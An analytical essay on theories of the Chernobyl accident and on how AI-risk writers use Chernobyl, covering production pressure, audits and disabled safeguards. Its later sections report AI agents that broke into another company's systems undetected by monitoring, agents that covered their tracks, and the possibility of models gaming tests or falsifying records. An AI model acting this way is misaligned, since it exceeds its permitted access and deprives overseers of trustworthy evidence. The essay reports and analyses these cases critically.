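Calcines Pedreira rejects Perrow's framework for Chernobyl and calls the accident "post-normal". He argues that the RBMK descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, and that its designers meant it to produce both plutonium and electricity. Operators could replace its fuel without shutting it down, which would have made plutonium easy to collect. In his view, this double purpose, which neither the Soviet reports nor INSAG-7 mentions, explains both the dangerous effect of steam and the secrecy. He adds that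 the designers' and operators' sides still disagree about whether the reactor went out of control before anyone pressed the shutdown button, and that nobody has settled how many explosions there were or of what kind.

The RBMK's military ancestry is real and a useful addition to the official reports. The argument about the steam effect is weaker. The commission attributed that effect to the wish to make electricity cheaper by burning fuel for a long time. Weapons plutonium comes from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor, so the two purposes conflicted here. Calcines Pedreira also acknowledges that it is unclear whether anyone ever collected weapons plutonium from an RBMK.

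Calcines Pedreira's appeal to the disputed causes doesn't justify the label either. The advisory group asked whether it mattered which weakness had set off the accident, when any of several could have done so. It probably doesn't matter for classifying the accident, because all the rival explanations depend on a reactor in which extra steam raises the power, and engineers had measured that effect since the 1970s. Calcines Pedreira also complains that Perrow accepted the version that blamed only the operators, but Perrow blamed designers and managers too in his 2001 article.

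Downer proposed a different category, the "epistemic accident", in which engineers act on a belief that is well founded but false. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in 1988. Engineers believed that no fatigue crack could grow from an invisible size to 40 inches between inspections. They hadn't realised that a row of tiny cracks between rivets could suddenly join into one. Perrow would have to class this as a component failure, and therefore preventable, but Downer argues that more care would not have prevented it, because all the available tests and experience had supported the belief.

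Something similar happened early in the RBMK's history. The designers calculated that if the core lost all its water, the reactivity would rise at first and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations showed a large rise instead. Downer's category might have fitted an explosion in a reactor's first months of operation. But start-up and operating measurements from 1973 onward showed the steam effect growing as the fuel aged, and a calculation in 1980 contradicted the original prediction, so by 1986 the designers' prediction was no longer well founded. The operators could still reasonably trust the shutdown button, but only because others had not shared what they knew.

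### Can the category settle cases?

Some critics think the whole dispute rests on a poor classification. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow defined complexity and coupling vaguely and then applied them to entire industries, although engineers can choose how complex or tightly coupled each design will be. They quote a footnote in which Perrow conceded that he might have inferred a system's properties from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. That would make the theory circular. The RBMK illustrates their point about design. After 1986, engineers cut the time for inserting the rods from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate set that acts within 2.5 seconds. These changes greatly altered how much time the system allowed, but they would not change the position of nuclear plants on Perrow's chart.

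Leveson and colleagues also argue that accidents need not involve a failed component. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software registered a normal vibration in the landing legs as a touchdown and cut the engines. Each part did what its specification required. Chernobyl partly fits this description, since the control rods began to descend as their designers had intended. Perrow can still call Chernobyl a component failure because he counts design as a component. But by that standard, almost any bad interaction is a design failure, including the indicator light at Three Mile Island.

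The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that the category of normal accidents covers very few accidents, is little help in preventing them, and has no clear measure of how complex or tightly coupled a system must be before an accident becomes inevitable. In a 2001 paper, he re-examined Three Mile Island and concluded that even this accident was a management failure. Downer answers that a small category can still be real, and that it is useful to know that some accidents cannot be prevented.

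These criticisms weaken Perrow's theory more than his verdict on Chernobyl. If the boundary is vague, borderline cases will stay in dispute, and Three Mile Island may be one of them, but Chernobyl is some way from the boundary. We can also assess Chernobyl without the terms "complexity" and "coupling" by asking whether responsible people knew of the fault, had a remedy and failed to use it, and the documents provide fairly direct evidence on that.

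### Avoidable, but likely

A more troublesome objection is that organizational failure may itself be predictable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), added group interests to Perrow's theory. Units within an organization protect their budgets and reputations, so they hide mistakes or blame someone else, and the organization learns less than it should. In a related argument, Lee Clarke and Perrow wrote in *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996) that organizations fail routinely and that their plans for rare disasters can be closer to fantasy than preparation.

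The Soviet record fits Sagan's account well. The head of the institute responsible for the reactor's physics chaired the meetings that cleared the reactor. In 1987 Volkov concluded that "an accident such as that at Chernobyl was inevitable", and his reasons were largely organizational. Scientists had done very few studies of the core and had disregarded conflicting results. Alarms for excessive power had repeatedly gone off after emergency shutdowns, when power should have been falling, and the power ministry had not demanded a thorough investigation.

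An accident can therefore be avoidable at every step and still be likely, given the people and institutions in charge. This is a weaker kind of inevitability than Perrow's, because changing the institutions could remove it. An independent regulator with the power to close plants might have forced the Soviet authorities to fix the rods, but no regulator can demand a fix for an interaction that nobody has imagined. The authorities announced the main repairs less than a month and a half after the explosion, although they had had the test results for more than two years.

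## How do writers on AI risk use Chernobyl, and do the comparisons hold?

Writers on AI who otherwise agree on little use Chernobyl as an example. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use it in an argument about disasters as severe as human extinction. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also use it, but they reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself and want more attention on the organizations that build and run today's systems. Both groups draw lessons about organizations, and those lessons are mostly sounder than the details offered to support them.

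### Pressure without a competitor

Hendrycks and colleagues treat competition as one source of AI risk and careless organizations as another. To separate the two, they use Chernobyl as an example of a disaster without competition. It was a state-run project where an "inadequately prepared night shift crew" mishandled a test. They are right about the lack of competition, since no rival was threatening to take the plant's customers. But they are wrong that the disaster happened "in the absence of external pressures".

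Shteynberg's commission described bonuses and penalties that favoured output over safety. An essay from the Hoover Institution, written about twenty years after the accident, adds Mikhail Gorbachev's 1986 policy of "acceleration" and a habit of finishing projects early whatever the consequences. It cites the former Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev, who argued that engineers should have tested the turbine system before the reactor's certification in 1984. INSAG-7 supports the claim that unit 4 went into service without this test, which by 1986 was more than two years overdue. This is probably the best example of production pressure at Chernobyl, though the evidence for the motive comes from Medvedev's account.

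The evidence about the night of the accident is weaker. Kroll and colleagues write that the delay helped factories meet end-of-quarter quotas, but the quarter had ended on 31 March. The Hoover essay says the factories were racing to meet end-of-month targets, which is possible. Kroll and colleagues also blame the delay for a hazard that the late shift didn't recognize, but the reactivity margin had recovered by the time the crew resumed reducing power. According to the Hoover essay, only the day and evening shifts had received an explanation of the test, and superiors intimidated the operators into raising the power. INSAG-7 and the Soviet reports printed with it support neither claim.

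Correcting the history strengthens the main argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it means production pressure can arise without a competitor. It also complicates one of their remedies. They suggest that governments may eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint project like the physics laboratory CERN, to reduce the risk of a race. But the Soviet nuclear industry was already under public control, and until 1984 its regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. A public AI project would need an outside regulator as much as a private company does.

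Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed argument about pressure at AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, but they draw on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, not Chernobyl. Their title comes from Diane Vaughan's idea that organizations come to accept unsafe practices when nothing goes wrong. They say that a slipping schedule at NASA reversed the burden of proof, so that engineers had to show that a launch was unsafe. They think the same has happened at AI companies, where people arguing for caution have to overcome people arguing for speed.

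They acknowledge that this evidence proves little. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, which fits the theory that standards are slipping but also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose a way to distinguish the two, but leave the test to future work. If companies are learning, policy changes should follow new safety information, and if standards are slipping, the changes should follow competitors' moves.

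The paper acknowledges that it mixes company and state programmes, and it asks whether safety commitments erode differently under a government. Chernobyl would have helped with that question because it is a well-documented government case. It only partly fits the paper's theory, though, because Soviet engineers had not simply grown used to a warning sign. The Kurchatov Institute had described the danger in a letter and asked for a redesign. Perrow's objection to Vaughan, that managers had overruled people who spoke up, applies here too.

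### Questions and blame

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a second lesson from Chernobyl, that staff need a "questioning attitude". They think questioning the reactor's safety during the test might have prevented the explosion. The crew could have abandoned the test after the power collapsed. But the emergency shutdown may already have been unsafe by then, and nobody in the room knew enough to ask about the control rods.

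The people who did know had raised the problem in 1983, and nobody acted. Kroll and colleagues make a general point about safety culture that fits this case better. They write that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive. At an AI company, someone outside the product team therefore needs the power to stop a release, which Barkett and colleagues also recommend.

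Kroll and colleagues' comparison with Chernobyl holds when they discuss blame. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. Their examples include a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation, and the safety driver charged after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The Chernobyl crew are another example, since INSAG-1 accused them of breaking rules that turned out not to exist, such as a minimum power of 700 megawatts.

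Elsewhere, however, Kroll and colleagues go too far in the crew's defence when they write that investigators found no specific component failure or "operator deviation from procedure". The crew let the margin fall below 15 rods, which the rules forbade, and left the water-level trip on the wrong setting. Kroll and colleagues want an example of a system that fails although all its parts work as intended. The control rods did move as designed, but the reactor's design was unsafe and broke Soviet safety rules.

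They are right that safe components don't guarantee a safe system. But an AI developer who relied on their version of Chernobyl might conclude that testing the components would have found nothing, when start-up tests had found the fault in the control rods in 1983.

### Safeguards switched off for a test

In late September 2026 Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards off. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan called the missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but did not name one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating with safeguards "intentionally not enabled" broke into another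 company's systems, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag their activity.

Here, as at Chernobyl, people deliberately turned off protections for a test, and the test caused harm. But most of the protections the Chernobyl crew switched off would probably not have saved the reactor. The worst failure was in the emergency shutdown, which they had left on. Chernobyl is therefore rather poor evidence that switching off safeguards causes disasters. It better supports checking the safeguards that remain on.

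AI companies can have a good reason to turn a safeguard off. A filter that blocks dangerous requests can also hide what a model can do, so a test of its most dangerous capabilities may have to run without the filter. Safety then depends on containing the model and monitoring it closely, much as safety at Chernobyl depended on the shutdown button. Somebody should check that the containment and monitoring work under the conditions of that test, which Soviet engineers had not done for the shutdown system.

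The Chernobyl test plan is another useful comparison, because the planners thought of the test as only an electrical experiment. A company could make the same mistake by treating a model evaluation as only a measurement, when running the model is itself the hazardous step.

Chan also doubted that the evaluations companies publish before a release represent how they have used the model. If he is right, a model can pass these evaluations and still cause trouble inside the company in conditions the tests did not cover.

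### Secrecy and outside review

Soviet secrecy did its worst damage by keeping the reactor's faults from its operators. In AI, arguments about secrecy are usually about what companies let outsiders check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors to examine companies' security, decision-making and internal use of models as well as released products, because a model can do harm without reaching the public. They accept that many details should stay confidential, so auditors would see the details and publish their conclusions.

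They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not feasible yet. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Chernobyl gives this proposal good support, because outside reviewers would have needed only to read the existing test results.

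Recent reviews of the AI company Anthropic give some idea of how much reviewers' access matters. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published one in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

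Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic then gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. But before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, because it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there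 were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is about the danger of AI speeding up its own development. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

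Anthropic's redactions are very different from the Soviet Union's conduct in 1986. The Soviet delegation in Vienna did not disclose the fault in the rods, and the experts there had no independent reviewer to tell them that something was missing. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also defensible on safety grounds if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous.

The 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant is a closer comparison, because the Chernobyl staff never learned its cause. An AI company that withholds evidence to avoid helping competitors could also withhold news of a hazard that its competitors share. But publishing a finding doesn't force anyone to act. In 1984 the RBMK's designers told every plant that they planned to limit how many control rods could be raised, and then never imposed the limit.

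### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, correctly report that Perrow contrasted Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger with normal accidents and attributed all three to serious managerial failures. They were looking for lessons on how several institutions might jointly govern powerful AI, so they also list organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and several nuclear plants. The two lists fit together well, because if Chernobyl was avoidable, it makes sense to study organizations that avoid such accidents.

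Hendrycks and colleagues write that accidents are inevitable even without competition or malice, but their first two examples are Challenger and Chernobyl, neither of which Perrow considered inevitable. When they explain his theory a little later, they use Three Mile Island, which fits it.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) rely more heavily on normal accident theory. They write that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, and that giving AI a broader role makes a system harder to understand and such accidents more common. Perrow's claim was narrower because, as they acknowledge, he required both complexity and tight coupling.

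They also describe a normal accident as one that the system's operators cannot understand. Chernobyl would count by that definition, but Perrow's definition also depends on what the designers knew. The two definitions may agree more often for AI, because even the developers often can't explain what a neural network does.

Williams and Yampolskiy qualify the claim that accidents are inevitable. Following earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues, they note that an inevitable accident may not matter in practice if it is likely to take longer to happen than the system's working life. Well-run organizations can stay safe for long periods, until daily practice drifts too far from written procedure. Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. This suggests that most AI failures are accidents, but not how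 many are normal accidents. Perrow thought ordinary component failures were far more common than normal accidents in any industry.

### A "Chernobyl moment"

A 2025 article in Just Security, an online law and policy publication, warns that a single large AI disaster could turn Americans against the technology, as accidents turned them against nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. The article links Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says that after Chernobyl countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before. It recommends light oversight now, including expert government staff and a central system for reporting AI incidents, to avoid much heavier regulation later.

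This argument doesn't depend on why Chernobyl exploded. American opinion had turned against nuclear power two years before Chernobyl, after Three Mile Island, which never became a catastrophe. Perrow put the two accidents in different classes, yet both seem to have hurt the industry. His classification creates a small problem for the article, which calls the nuclear accidents preventable. If he was right about Three Mile Island, better oversight might not have prevented the accident that first turned the public against nuclear power.

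The construction figures show a correlation, and countries may also have stopped building reactors because of cost or weak demand. Blocking a reactor is also easier than withdrawing software that people already use, although the public could still oppose new data centres.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make governments regulate AI. In Russell's account, the backlash that Just Security presents as something to avoid is what finally makes governments act. Both accounts assume that the disaster would be small enough to recover from.

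### Where reactors and AI differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use Chernobyl mainly for its physics. A chain reaction can amplify itself faster than people can respond, and the margin between normal operation and an explosion is narrow. They expect AI to be difficult to control for similar reasons. Their account of the physics is accurate, but engineers know that the danger begins at a reactivity of one β, and nobody has a comparable number for AI systems. The comparison illustrates what such a process would be like but doesn't show that AI development is one.

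Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers have a well-established theory, while AI developers do not understand how their own systems work. This slightly overstates how well the RBMK was understood, since its designers were wrong for years about what would happen if the core lost its water. Still, somebody had measured the fault in the control rods and knew how to reduce it. Developers who can't find out why a model misbehaves are in a worse position. Chernobyl is a good argument for acting on known hazards, but it is less useful for hazards that nobody has identified, where Perrow's normal accident or Downer's epistemic accident may be a better guide.

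A reactor also has no goals. Its control rods could not have performed well in the 1983 tests just to pass them, and it had no motive to falsify the logs and computer tape that the commission later used to reconstruct the night of the accident. AI agents may leave less reliable evidence. Manning told reporters that some agents had tried to cover their tracks, and Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable".

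Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a leaked or stolen model could spread beyond its developer's control because software is easy to copy. The Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across Europe, but it could not produce more reactors. RBMK reactors could still share faults, as copies of a model can, because they all had the same basic design. Copying can also help with repairs, since a company can update a model on its own servers for all users at once, while Soviet engineers had to modify each reactor. But the company can't update copies it no longer controls.

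People write about Chernobyl because it exploded. They rarely write about the uneventful operation of other RBMKs, which had run for years with similar rods and under similar management. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how organizations fail, "not how often they end in failure", and a single case can show even less about frequency. Estimating that frequency for AI companies would require including the tests that went slightly wrong and harmed nobody. Barkett and colleagues recommend collecting such reports anonymously and without blame, as American aviation already does.
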